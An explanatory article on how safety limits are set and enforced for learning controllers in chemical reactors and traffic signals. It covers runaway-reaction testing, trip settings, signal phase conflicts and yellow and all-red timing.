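# Safety limits for learning controllers in chemical plants and traffic control: fixed constraints and learned behaviour

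## What is a learning controller, and what is a safety limit?

A controller repeatedly measures a process and adjusts it to keep it in the state its operators want. At most chemical plants and road junctions, an engineer wrote the controller's rule by hand. A learning controller instead gets its rule from data or from trial and error, in which the software tries actions, records the results and shifts towards the actions that worked better. A safety limit is a condition that the process must not break, even if breaking it would improve performance. The limit may be a temperature, a pressure, or the few seconds when every light at a junction is red. A controller that improves by trying unfamiliar actions may try one that breaks a limit.

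### The control loop

Every controller works in a loop. A sensor measures the process, logic turns the measurement into a decision, and an actuator (a valve, a heater, a lamp) carries out the decision. The sensor then measures the result and the loop starts again. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same three-part division.

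Reactor 6, at a factory in Louisville, Kentucky, was a 2,500-gallon steel vessel for cooking sugar into caramel colouring. An industrial computer controlled it through two loops. In the first, the computer read the pressure and opened or closed a vent valve in small steps to hold the pressure at its set point, the value the operators had chosen. In the second, it sent steam or cooling water through coils on the vessel's inside wall. The temperature set point was 300°F (149°C). The steam shut off above that temperature, and the computer turned on the cooling water at 305°F.

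As sugar breaks down, it gives off carbon dioxide and heat, and the heat makes it break down faster. A vessel like this can therefore have a runaway reaction, which speeds up faster than cooling can control it. That happened on 12 November 2024, after the vent valve failed shut. The vessel burst and two employees died. These details come from *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the investigation report of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Reactor 6 ran on fixed rules, but a learning controller would have had the same sensors, valves and sugar.

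A signalled road junction has the same kind of loop. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, modelled a crossing of two streets. Cameras or connected vehicles supply a count of the vehicles in each lane, and the lamps are the actuators. The signal plan divides the traffic movements into eight phases, and two phases may run together only if they are compatible, which leaves eight permitted pairs. Each green must last a minimum time. A yellow and then a short red on all sides separate conflicting greens. This clearance interval gives vehicles already in the junction time to leave.

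### Fixed rules, planning and learning

*Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names two methods as arguably the most popular in chemical plants. The simpler is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which responds to the gap between a measured value and its set point. Suppose a reactor is at 290°F and its set point is 300°F. The proportional term adds steam in proportion to the gap. The integral term adds more if the gap has lasted a while, and the derivative term reduces the steam if the gap is already closing fast. PID control needs no forecast of the process, but it does not normally find the best way to run the process.

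Model predictive control plans by using a mathematical model to predict how the process will behave over a window of time. It searches for the series of actions that scores best without breaking the limits, which are written into the calculation as explicit constraints. It applies the first action, then measures the process and plans again. How well this works depends on how accurate the model is.

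Traffic signals also range from fixed to adaptive control. Fixed-time signals follow a timetable built from past traffic counts. Actuated signals, the prevailing practice according to Kwesiga and colleagues, use simple rules to extend or end a green light when detectors register vehicles. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS continually adjust their timings using traffic flow models.

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a score instead of the control rule. The *state* is the information the controller has about the process at a given moment. For a reactor, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses temperature and concentration. At Kwesiga's junction, the state is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. The *action* is what the controller can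 change, which is coolant flow or feed in the reactor and the next pair of phases at the junction. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, so "policy" is another name for a feedback controller.

After each action the learner receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went. Kwesiga and colleagues divide each vehicle's delay by 300 seconds, add up the results and put a minus sign in front. Two vehicles delayed by 30 and 60 seconds give a reward of −0.3. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected total,

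E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The junction's reward contains delay and nothing else. Every second of clearance interval counts against the learner, because it is a second in which few vehicles move, and no term in the score records why the interval is there.

To find better actions, the learner has to try some whose results it cannot predict, which is called *exploration*. In one common scheme, the learner takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the one that currently looks best. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a standard exercise in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. The learner eventually succeeds, but its performance during training is erratic and sometimes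 gets worse. This does no harm with a simulated pole, but in a heated vessel of sugar, a random action might turn on the steam at the wrong moment.

Most of the trial and error therefore takes place in a simulator. Kwesiga's learner trained in SUMO, a traffic simulator that models each vehicle individually, and such training commonly takes thousands of simulated runs. For bioreactors, Bloor and colleagues describe training a policy at length on an approximate model, then training it further on the true process so that it adapts to the model's errors. A learner can also learn from a fixed record of past operation without trying anything new, but it may then steer the process into conditions that the record barely covers.

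In simulation, Kwesiga's learner cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the traffic movement, compared with a well-tuned actuated signal. A version trained on a single traffic pattern did worse when the pattern changed substantially, while one trained on varied patterns kept its advantage. The test covered one hypothetical junction with no right turns and default driver behaviour, and the researchers do not consider the field ready for use on real roads. The results do not measure safety, which the set-up secured by other means. Schoellig and colleagues write that the reinforcement learning methods best suited to control "come without any safety guarantees".

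### Hard constraints and penalties

Control engineers write a limit as g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state, u is the action, and g is a function that is positive when the process breaks the limit. Reactor 6 had a rated maximum temperature of 355°F, so its limit is g = T − 355, where T is the temperature in °F. This gives −15 at 340°F, which is within the limit, and +5 at 360°F, which exceeds it. If a traffic light must stay green for at least, say, seven seconds, g is 7 minus the seconds of green so far, and the condition applies to any action that would end the green.

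A *hard constraint* admits only actions that keep g at or below zero. A *penalty* lets g go positive and charges for it. The difference shows up as soon as breaking the limit pays. Suppose that hotter batches finish sooner, so that each extra degree is worth $10 a batch, and that the steam can bring the vessel to 375°F. (The money and the 375°F are invented.)

| Rule given to the controller | Temperature chosen | Gain compared with 355°F |
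|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint, T ≤ 355°F | 355°F | $0 |
| Penalty of $6 per degree over | 375°F | $80 |
| Penalty of $15 per degree over | 355°F | $0 |
| Penalty of $1 × (degrees over)² | 360°F | $25 |

With the $6 penalty, each degree over the limit still earns $4, so the controller raises the temperature as far as the steam allows. With the squared penalty, it stops five degrees over the limit. Making the squared penalty five times heavier lowers the temperature it chooses to 356°F, but no finite weight lowers it to 355°F, because the penalty for the first small fraction of a degree over the limit is almost zero.

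The $15 penalty gives the same answer as the hard constraint, which is an instance of a general result. Schoellig and colleagues state that for convex problems, roughly those in which any local best choice is also the best overall, a large enough penalty proportional to the violation reproduces the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists. How large the penalty must be depends on what the violation earns. If the price of caramel doubles and each degree becomes worth $20, the $15 penalty is too small and the controller returns to 375°F, while the hard constraint still holds. Training a neural network to run a nonlinear plant is not a convex problem, so its designers cannot count on this result.

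Penalties have an advantage over hard constraints when no permitted action is left. If the temperature is going to pass 355°F whatever the valves do, a planner with a hard constraint finds no solution, but one with a penalty still picks the least bad action. Many predictive controllers soften their limits for this reason.

Reinforcement learning often uses a weaker condition, a cap on the *expected* amount of violation. If the cap is an average of one degree per batch, a controller can meet it even when one batch in twenty runs 20 degrees over the limit. Bloor and colleagues call such constraints "typically insufficient for most engineering systems", which seems right for a vessel that a single large violation could burst. Hard constraints remain a major challenge for learning in process control, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable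 Control* (2025).

### From normal range to design limit

Several temperatures matter when running a reactor, and people mix them up. Jim Klein and Jim Thompson, two process safety consultants, found this confusion so often in plant audits that they wrote about it in *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* (Chemical Processing, 2021). Their example uses a normal range of 100–120°C. The higher values in this table are invented to complete the example.

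| Temperature | Name | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 100–120°C | Normal operating range | The controller does its ordinary work |
| 125°C | Alarm | A signal tells an operator to act |
| 135°C | Trip | Equipment cuts the heat automatically, without waiting for anyone |
| 150°C | Design limit | Beyond this the vessel may fail |

The edges of the normal range are *operating limits*. *Operating Limits*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), ties them mainly to product quality and efficiency. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines *safe upper and lower limits* as the design limits of the equipment. A plant might reasonably let a controller discover that 117°C makes a better product than 110°C, but the design limit depends on the strength of the vessel and stays the same even if exceeding it would improve the product.

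Alarm settings also differ from safety limits. Engineers choose many of them for quality or convenience, but Klein and Thompson found plants that cited them as if they were the limits. Companies also use the term "safe operating limit" in different ways. The CSB uses it for a value beyond which a serious accident may follow unless someone acts at once. On Reactor 6, that value was the same as the vessel's rated maximum of 355°F.

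The gaps between the values leave time to respond. An operator needs some minutes between alarm and trip, and after a trip the process may keep heating for a while before the cooling takes effect. On Reactor 6 the cooling water came on at 305°F, 50 degrees below the limit. The temperature rise slowed, then resumed, and nine minutes later the vessel burst. A traffic junction has no such margin, because two crossing streams with a green light are in danger immediately. The protection therefore has to stop the signals from ever showing that combination.

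### Setting, enforcing and learning

Setting a limit, enforcing it, and learning to work within it are three jobs that are easily confused. At Louisville, the company set limits for its reactors in 2011, after the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency had required it to bring in an outside consultant, and later added figures for Reactor 6. The documented limit was correct, but the company relied on people to enforce it. The written procedure told staff to pull a fire alarm and evacuate, but there was no automatic alarm at the limit, and key staff did not know its value. They were still looking for the fault when the temperature passed 355°F.

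In research on junctions, people usually set the limits, ordinary software enforces them, and the learner controls what is left, which varies between designs. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) fixes the order of the phases and lets the learner decide only how long each green lasts. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) lets the learner pick any of eight non-conflicting phases, but a five-second clearance interval always runs. Kwesiga's learner also picks the next phases, but an action mask first removes the forbidden choices. In all these designs, as long as the surrounding software works, the learner cannot give crossing streams a green at the same time, even if it is badly wrong about traffic.

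*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) instead builds traffic constraints into the learning and estimates the penalty for breaking them.

That difference in design reflects a wider dispute. Some people want safety limits kept outside the learner, where training cannot alter them. Long-standing practice in process safety supports this view. HSE asks that protective systems, such as the safety instrumented systems that carry out trips, be sufficiently independent of the control system. Others hold that some limits can be learned, and that some must be, because nobody can write them down in advance. Schoellig and colleagues note that in practice the constraints may be partly or entirely unknown, and describe learning from data as a way to fill such gaps. This approach depends largely on whether anyone can collect enough data about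 a limit without crossing it.

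## How do engineers decide which process conditions are forbidden?

Chemical engineers collect data from beyond the limits in a laboratory, using a small sample in a cell built to contain a runaway. They then combine the measurements with calculations about the full-size plant. The steps are to list possible failures, run laboratory tests, calculate a heat balance, choose a trip setting and produce a written record, but engineers go back and forth between them because a surprising test result can add a failure to the list.

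### Listing what could go wrong

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured way of making the list. A small team goes through the plant drawings section by section. At each pipe or vessel, the members combine guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less* and *other than* with quantities such as flow, temperature and composition. They ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For a reactor with a cooling jacket and a slow feed of one ingredient, part of the record might look like this:

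| Deviation | Possible cause | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No cooling flow | Pump stops | The reaction heats itself |
| More feed | Valve sticks open | Unreacted feed builds up |
| Less stirring | Motor fails | Feed collects in a layer, then reacts all at once |
| Other than the intended ingredient | Wrong drum | An unplanned reaction |

The result of a HAZOP depends on who is on the team. The US process safety rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, eCFR), accepts HAZOP as one of several methods and requires a team with expertise in both engineering and process operations. At least one employee on the team must have experience with the process being studied, and one member must know the method of analysis.

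Checklists help with deviations that nobody on the team has encountered. In a bulletin on runaway reactions, the European Commission (2016) lists 29 common upsets, including a change of catalyst supplier and procedure steps done out of order. The Commission studied 90 accidents and found that the lack of a proper hazard analysis was one of the main factors.

A HAZOP does not produce numbers. The team can see that too much heat is bad for the reactor, but someone has to test the chemicals to find the temperature at which the trouble starts.

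### Testing small samples

HSE recommends starting with a literature survey and theoretical calculations, but says they cannot replace testing. The simplest test is differential scanning calorimetry (DSC), which heats a few milligrams of a sample, measures the heat it gives off, and shows roughly the temperature at which it begins to decompose. Engineers then identify the worst failure they can foresee, such as a loss of cooling or stirring, and imitate it in an adiabatic calorimeter, which lets almost no heat escape. The trade magazine Industria Química explains that a large reactor without cooling behaves in much the same way, because its surface area is small relative to its volume.

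Accelerating rate calorimetry (ARC) is one adiabatic method. The instrument heats the sample in steps, pausing after each one to let the temperature settle and check for any further rise. Once the sample starts to heat itself, the instrument records temperature and pressure until the reaction ends. When the CSB ran a similar test on the Louisville ingredients, the pressure reached 1,509 pounds per square inch, about 20 times Reactor 6's rating. Samples of the mixture behind the 2007 explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida damaged their test cells beyond repair, according to the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*.

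The test cell absorbs some of the heat, so engineers have to correct the result before applying it to a large vessel. Suppose warming the cell by one degree takes half as much heat as warming the sample. A measured rise of 80°C then corresponds to about 120°C in a reactor whose walls absorb little by comparison.

Sheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process*, applied all these tests to one process. The process adds nitric acid to an ingredient dissolved in sulfuric acid, as a step in making a crop-protection chemical. In DSC, all four raw materials fell into the lowest risk class. The finished mixture was much less stable, and in ARC it began to heat itself at 106°C.

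That does not make 105°C safe. Below the temperature at which an instrument first detects heating, the reaction may still be running slowly. Engineers therefore estimate how long the mixture would take to reach its fastest rate of reaction if no heat escaped:

time to maximum rate = c R T² / (q E).

Here c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, R is the gas constant, T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the heat a kilogram gives off each second at that temperature, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction speeds up with heat. For a mixture at 100°C with typical values of c (2 kJ per kilogram per degree) and E (100 kJ per mole), a heat release of only about 0.27 watts per kilogram gives a time of 24 hours. At first the mixture would warm by about half a degree an hour, which an operator could easily miss.

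For the nitration mixture, Sheng and colleagues found a time of 24 hours at 95.7°C, eight hours at 105.4°C and one hour at 126.85°C. Many assessments use the 24-hour temperature as the limit. The 24-hour figure is a convention about how much time people need to respond, so the limit depends on judgement as well as measurement.

The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable gives a cruder general rule of staying at least 100°C below the temperature at which a dangerous reaction starts. After Sheng's team mixed the nitration liquid with water to stop the reaction, ARC first detected heating at 101°C, so this rule would forbid anything above about 1°C, even though the estimated 24-hour temperature was 37.9°C. The rule is conservative here, but it would forbid a step that a plant can run safely by adding the liquid slowly.

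The tests also matter when software chooses the experiments. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* warns that algorithms may suggest reactions at unsafe temperatures or concentrations, and stresses that chemists need to use laboratory calorimetry to understand the heat of a reaction before they scale it up.

### The heat balance and the point of no return

Engineers use laboratory data to determine how much heat the reaction produces, and the plant's design to determine how much the cooling can remove. According to the European Commission's bulletin, heat production rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only linearly, so above some temperature the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

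Suppose a reaction gives off 100 kW at 150°C and doubles every 10°C, and the cooling can remove at most 300 kW. (These figures are invented, and they treat the cooling capacity as fixed.)

| Temperature | Heat produced | Cooling to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 100 kW | 200 kW |
| 160°C | 200 kW | 100 kW |
| 166°C | about 300 kW | none |
| 170°C | 400 kW | 100 kW too little |
| 180°C | 800 kW | 500 kW too little |

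The exact crossing point comes from setting production equal to removal:

100 × 2^((T − 150)/10) = 300, so T = 150 + 10 × log₂ 3 ≈ 165.8°C.

Above about 166°C, the reactor heats up even with the cooling fully open. The temperature then keeps rising until the ingredients run out, the vessel fails, or something other than the ordinary cooling stops it.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because a rise of only 16 degrees triples the heat output. If deposits on the cooling surface reduce the cooling capacity from 300 kW to 250 kW, the point of no return falls to about 163°C. Engineers should therefore base the calculation on the worst cooling the plant is likely to have, rather than on the capacity of a clean, new jacket.

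### Equipment limits

The vessel also has design limits, and its relief valve opens at a set pressure. Engineers compare these values with the chemical limits and use whichever the process would reach first. If the invented reactor's vessel can withstand 200°C, the chemical limit applies, because control is lost at 166°C.

The gap can be very wide. Sheng's nitration mixture boils at 320°C, the technical limit for that step, but its 24-hour temperature is 95.7°C. The CSB later found that the main reaction at Louisville could start at 243°F (117°C), more than 100°F below the vessel's rated maximum.

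Fitting a relief valve does not always let engineers widen the range of permitted conditions. *Knowing and Controlling the Risks of Semi-Batch Alkoxylation Reactions* (Lötgering-Lin, Salg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chemical company BASF protects reactors in which ethylene oxide or propylene oxide reacts with other ingredients to make products such as detergents. BASF keeps the predicted pressure below the point at which the valve opens, because opening it would release toxic and flammable material. The valve also cannot control the pressure if the mixture starts to decompose.

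### Setting the trip

A trip at 166°C would come too late. Suppose the cooling pump fails and the trip has to stop the feed and start a backup supply that can remove the same 300 kW. The sensor needs time to register the change, the valves need time to move, and cold water needs time to reach the jacket. If all this takes three minutes and the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, the reactor warms by 6°C before the trip takes effect. The sensor may also read 2°C too low. The setting is therefore

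166 − 6 − 2 = 158°C.

The rate of 2°C a minute should be the fastest rise expected between the trip and the point of no return. A rate measured at the trip temperature would be too low, because the reaction's heat output rises from about 174 kW at 158°C to about 300 kW at 166°C. With the dirty cooling jacket, the same allowances give a trip temperature of 155°C.

The alarm is set lower than the trip. HSE asks engineers to consider the available time before deciding which emergency measures are suitable. If the reactor normally runs at 150°C, the alarm and the trip have to fit within eight degrees. A designer who finds that too tight can speed up the valves or install more cooling, either of which justifies a higher setting.

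### When unreacted feed builds up

Many reactors run in semi-batch mode, in which one ingredient starts in the vessel and another flows in gradually. Closing the feed valve soon stops the reaction from producing heat if the feed reacts as it arrives, but any unreacted feed that has built up leaves a store of energy in the vessel. The reactor may still look normal, with its temperature exactly on the set point.

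Engineers calculate how hot the vessel would get if the cooling failed and everything in it reacted:

T_max = T + (ΔH / c) × w.

T is the current temperature, ΔH is the heat released by each kilogram of unreacted feed, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the mixture by one degree, and w is the unreacted feed's share of the total mass. T_max is usually called the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction. According to the glossary of the French technical encyclopaedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the figure covers only the main reaction and assumes that the feed stops immediately. If the feed valve sticks open, the figure is too low.

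do-mpc's *Industrial polymerization reactor*, an example supplied with a software toolbox for predictive control, gives realistic numbers. The reactor runs at 90°C and makes a polymer from a liquid monomer. T_max must stay below 109°C. Each kilogram of monomer releases 950 kJ, and warming a kilogram of the mixture by one degree takes 5 kJ, so

90 + 190 × w ≤ 109, which gives w ≤ 0.10.

At most a tenth of the contents may be unreacted monomer. The simulated batch starts with 853 kg of monomer in about 10,880 kg of contents, or 7.8 percent, which gives a T_max of 104.9°C.

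This becomes a limit on the feed rate. Two-thirds of the feed is monomer and the rest is water. Let F be the feed in kilograms an hour and r the monomer that the reaction uses up in an hour. Once the unreacted share has reached 10 percent, it stays there or falls only if

0.667 F − r ≤ 0.10 F, so F ≤ r / 0.567.

If the reaction uses 3,000 kg an hour, the feed may not exceed about 5,290 kg an hour. If the reaction slows to half that rate, the permitted feed also halves. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) describes a gas-fed reactor where the controller can achieve a similar effect by lowering the gas pressure, which reduces both the monomer supply and the heat load when cooling is the limiting factor.

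Running the reactor cooler can make the build-up worse, because a cold mixture reacts slowly while the feed keeps arriving. BASF therefore heats the mixture to a minimum temperature before adding any oxide. A reactor like this needs a lower temperature limit as well as an upper one.

The best permitted way to run such a reactor is often at the limit. In *Optimization of a Semi-Batch Reaction System under Safety Constraints*, Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues calculated the feed pattern that gives the most product in a fixed time. In their constant-coolant example, the feed ran at full speed until T_max reached its ceiling, then slowed just enough to hold it there. This pattern made about 20 percent more product than the best constant feed.

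A learning controller with the same goal also moves towards the limit. In *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) tested one on a simulation of the polymer reactor with the same 109°C ceiling. When the controller was set to maximise output and did not account for the uncertainty in its predictions, it severely violated the safety limit in its first batch. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, the best reinforcement learner that set the feed and coolant temperatures directly violated constraints in 1.54 percent of the simulated states, despite a high penalty for doing so.

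An error in the limit matters more with an optimiser than with a cautious operator who stays well inside it. The do-mpc example allows for a reaction heat up to 30 percent above the expected value. If the heat is 30 percent higher, the permitted share of unreacted monomer falls from 10 percent to 7.7 percent.

### Limits that are combinations

In the polymer reactor, the limit on unreacted monomer depends on temperature. It is 10 percent at 90°C but only 8.9 percent at 92°C. On a chart of temperature against composition, the limit is a sloping line, so a plant can cross it while each reading looks acceptable on its own.

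The point of no return also depends on composition. If a stronger mixture gives off twice as much heat at every temperature, the invented reactor loses control at about 156°C instead of 166°C, so the 158°C trip acts too late. In one accident described in the European Commission's bulletin, operators loaded a 40-tonne batch with 75 percent of a reactive ingredient instead of 50 percent. The reaction ran away and the vessel burst, killing three people. Adding a seemingly harmless substance can also shift the limit. Mixing Sheng's nitration liquid with water reduced its 24-hour temperature from 95.7°C to 37.9°C.

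Fire limits depend on the concentrations of both fuel and oxygen. Methane burns in ordinary air only when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 percent of the mixture. If added nitrogen lowers the oxygen below about 12 percent, methane will not burn at any concentration. Filling the space above a liquid with nitrogen is therefore a standard precaution, but it does not suit every chemical. Plants usually store acrylic acid under gas containing at least 5 percent oxygen, because oxygen helps stop the acid from polymerising, so too little oxygen is also dangerous in that tank.

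Ethylene oxide vapour can explode without oxygen. BASF tested mixtures of ethylene oxide, air and nitrogen at different temperatures and pressures, and fitted an equation that gives the highest safe pressure for a given amount of nitrogen. A pressure that is safe with plenty of nitrogen may be unsafe with less.

A plant can enforce a combined limit by calculating it continuously. BASF's safety system estimates the amount of unreacted ethylene oxide from pressure and temperature, because measuring it directly is difficult. It then predicts the temperature and pressure that a cooling failure would cause, adding margins for errors in the sensors and chemical data. The predicted temperature must not exceed a value from which decomposition would take at least 24 hours to heat the reactor to its design temperature. The predicted pressure must stay below the relief valve's setting, and the present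 pressure must satisfy the ethylene oxide equation. If any condition fails, the system closes the oxide feed and shuts off the heating.

Engineers can instead calculate one fixed pressure limit in advance from pessimistic assumptions about temperature, nitrogen and batch size, an option Lötgering-Lin and colleagues also describe. A fixed limit is easier to check and to build into simple equipment, but it forbids some safe conditions.

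### What the rule requires in writing

The US rule applies to listed hazardous chemicals above set quantities and to large amounts of flammable gas or liquid. Employers must compile written safety information before they carry out the hazard analysis. This information must include "safe upper and lower limits" for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and an evaluation of what happens if the process departs from them. It must also record the design basis of the relief system, the design codes used and the safety systems. The rule contains no formula for the limits, so each employer has to work them out.

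Operating procedures must cover the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and how to correct or avoid a deviation. A qualified team must update the hazard analysis at least every five years, and the employer must keep every version for the life of the process.

Later engineers can use these records to learn why a limit was set at a particular value. The rule did not cover the Louisville plant. Staff there never completed a HAZOP update called for after tests in 2012, and the designers of Reactor 6 did not know about the test results.

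A change in chemicals, equipment, technology or procedures can make an old limit wrong. Under the eCFR text, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who has to authorise it before making the change, and must update the safety information if the change affects it. If a learning controller's data suggest that 160°C would be a better trip setting than 158°C, a plant covered by this rule would have to review the new value this way before using it.

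## How are minimum distances and clearance times in traffic calculated?

Traffic engineers calculate how far a vehicle travels before it can stop or get clear, using measurements of how people drive and walk. They have no small-scale test for a collision like the one chemists use for a runaway reaction. Air traffic planners calculate the chance that two aircraft are not where they should be. Both calculations also depend on decisions about how much risk and delay to accept.

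### Which movements may run together

The designer of a signalled junction lists the movements through it and marks every pair whose paths cross. Oregon Department of Transportation's *Signal Operation and Operational Approval* sets out the standard US scheme of eight phases. Each of the two streets has four, a through movement and a left turn in each direction. For a main street running east to west, the table looks like this:

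| May they run together? | Eastbound left | Eastbound through | Westbound left | Westbound through | Any side-street phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound left | – | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Eastbound through | Yes | – | No | Yes | No |
| Westbound left | Yes | No | – | Yes | No |
| Westbound through | No | Yes | Yes | – | No |

The side street follows the same pattern. The eight phases form 28 pairs. Sixteen are forbidden because they combine phases from both streets, and four more because they combine a left turn with oncoming traffic. Kwesiga's learner chose from the remaining eight. If the lamps show a forbidden combination, a conflict monitor in the signal cabinet switches them to flashing.

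Geometry determines only part of the table. Many junctions let drivers turn left on an ordinary green through gaps in the oncoming traffic. The paths still cross, but the engineer relies on drivers to avoid a collision, and the rules require the turning driver to give way. Pedestrians who cross while the traffic alongside them has a green light also depend on turning drivers to give way.

Those rules come from the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes for the United States. The current version is the eleventh edition with a revision dated December 2025, according to FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD, December 2023* (2023). States may add to it, as the Wisconsin Department of Transportation does in *Highway Traffic Signals*. One of the manual's binding standards requires a yellow light after almost every green, with a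 length based on engineering practice. The manual gives no formula for that length, and its range of three to six seconds is non-binding guidance.

### Yellow time

When the light turns yellow, every driver should be able either to stop or to reach the junction before the red. Suppose a car approaches at speed v. The driver takes a time t to react, and the car travels vt. The driver then brakes at a steady rate a, which takes another v²/(2a). The stopping distance is

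x = vt + v²/(2a).

A driver farther away than x can stop. A driver nearer than x has to keep going, and needs at most x/v to reach the stop line. On a level road, the yellow should therefore last

Y = x/v = t + v/(2a).

FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an archived guide, gives the commonly used values of one second for t and 10 feet per second squared for a. At 45 mph, or 66 feet per second,

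Y = 1 + 66/20 = 4.3 seconds,

and the stopping distance is 284 feet. If the yellow lasted only 3.3 seconds, a car would cover 218 feet before the red. A driver between 218 and 284 feet away could neither stop at the normal rate nor arrive in time, and would have to brake hard or run the light. A downhill approach needs about 0.1 seconds more for each percent of slope.

Most US agencies now use some version of the formula, which goes back to a 1960 paper by Gazis, Herman and Maradudin. Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study*, note that the 1960 paper was written to give insight into the problem, not to guide practitioners.

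The usual values for reaction time and braking rate are based on measurements that vary a good deal. In one study that Cesme and colleagues review, drivers took one second to react on average, but 15 percent took longer than 1.33 seconds. In another, the median braking rate was 9.9 feet per second squared, and 15 percent of drivers braked at 7.2 or less. A driver with both the slower reaction and the gentler braking would need a yellow light of 5.9 seconds at 45 mph. That figure is probably too high, because drivers brake harder when they are closer to the line, and some of those who braked gently had plenty of room.

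The length of the yellow also depends on which speed an agency puts into the formula. Some use the speed limit, and others use the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay below. Where nobody has measured that speed, the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), a professional body, suggests estimating it by adding 7 mph to the limit. On a road with a 45 mph limit, this lengthens the yellow from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds.

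Some researchers would instead base the yellow time on what drivers do. A 1985 study of seven junctions found that 95 percent of the drivers who kept going reached the stop line within about 4.5 seconds, whatever their speed. This suggests using a single yellow time everywhere, but in a later study the time needed ranged from about three to five seconds across junctions. Cesme and colleagues think a uniform value could be risky without more research.

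State law can change the required length of the yellow more than any of these measurements. In 39 states, a driver may enter the junction at any time during the yellow. West Virginia lets a driver enter on yellow only if stopping is unsafe and the car can clear the junction before the red. At a 70-foot junction, a yellow long enough to include the crossing would last about 5.7 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds under the ordinary formula.

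Turning traffic has caused the sharpest recent dispute. A driver who turns left slows down on the way to the line and so takes longer to get there. ITE's *Guidelines for Determining Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals*, published in 2020, therefore extended the formula. If the driver slows at rate a from v to a turning speed u, and covers the rest of the stopping distance at u, the time becomes

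Y = t + (v − u)/a + u/(2a).

For a car that approaches at 45 mph and turns at 20 mph (29.3 feet per second), this gives 1 + 3.7 + 1.5, or about 6.1 seconds, which is above the MUTCD's suggested maximum. Critics reply that turning drivers start to slow well before the light changes, so the formula overestimates the time they need. Measurements of driver behaviour could settle this, and Cesme and colleagues list it among the research still needed. ITE's *An Update on Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Intervals* (2023) described the debate as marked by "divergent and strongly held positions".

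Crash evidence supports timing yellow lights well, but it doesn't identify an exact duration. According to an FHWA fact sheet, well-timed yellows reduce red-light running by 36 to 50 percent and crashes by 8 to 14 percent. Cesme and colleagues found no study of the effects of shortening a yellow. Cities do experiment with live signals, but within calculated values. For the City of Phoenix's *Yellow Light Timing Field Study Final Report*, researchers calculated intervals for twelve junctions with ITE's equations, introduced a new one every two weeks, and measured how often drivers ran the red. Violations are far more common than crashes, so a study can count enough of them in two weeks.

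### All-red time

A car that enters at the last moment of yellow still has to cross. If the junction is W feet wide and the car is L feet long, its back bumper is clear after

R = (W + L)/v.

For a 70-foot junction, a 20-foot car and a speed of 66 feet per second (45 mph), the all-red time R is 90/66, or about 1.4 seconds. At 20 mph the same car would need 3.1 seconds. Assuming a higher speed lengthens the yellow but shortens the all-red, so an engineer who uses one speed for both may leave too little time for slow vehicles to clear the junction.

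Some agencies subtract a second because drivers facing a new green take time to start. One study found an average start-up delay of 1.1 seconds. But a driver who is still rolling towards the light when it turns green may have no delay. The subtraction then leaves only 0.4 seconds of protection in this example.

A more detailed method calculates the clearance time for each pair of movements by taking the time the last car needs to leave the place where the two paths cross and subtracting the time the first car on the other path needs to reach it. In a comparison that Cesme and colleagues describe, ITE's formula gave about two seconds, while this method gave between almost zero and about one second, depending on which movement came next. US signal controllers cannot readily use this method because they set the clearance time based only on the phase that is ending. They use ITE's simpler formula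 instead and lose some capacity to the longer clearance time.

Longer all-red times may reduce crashes only temporarily. The archived FHWA manual cites a Minnesota study in which crashes fell for about a year after the change, but the reduction did not last.

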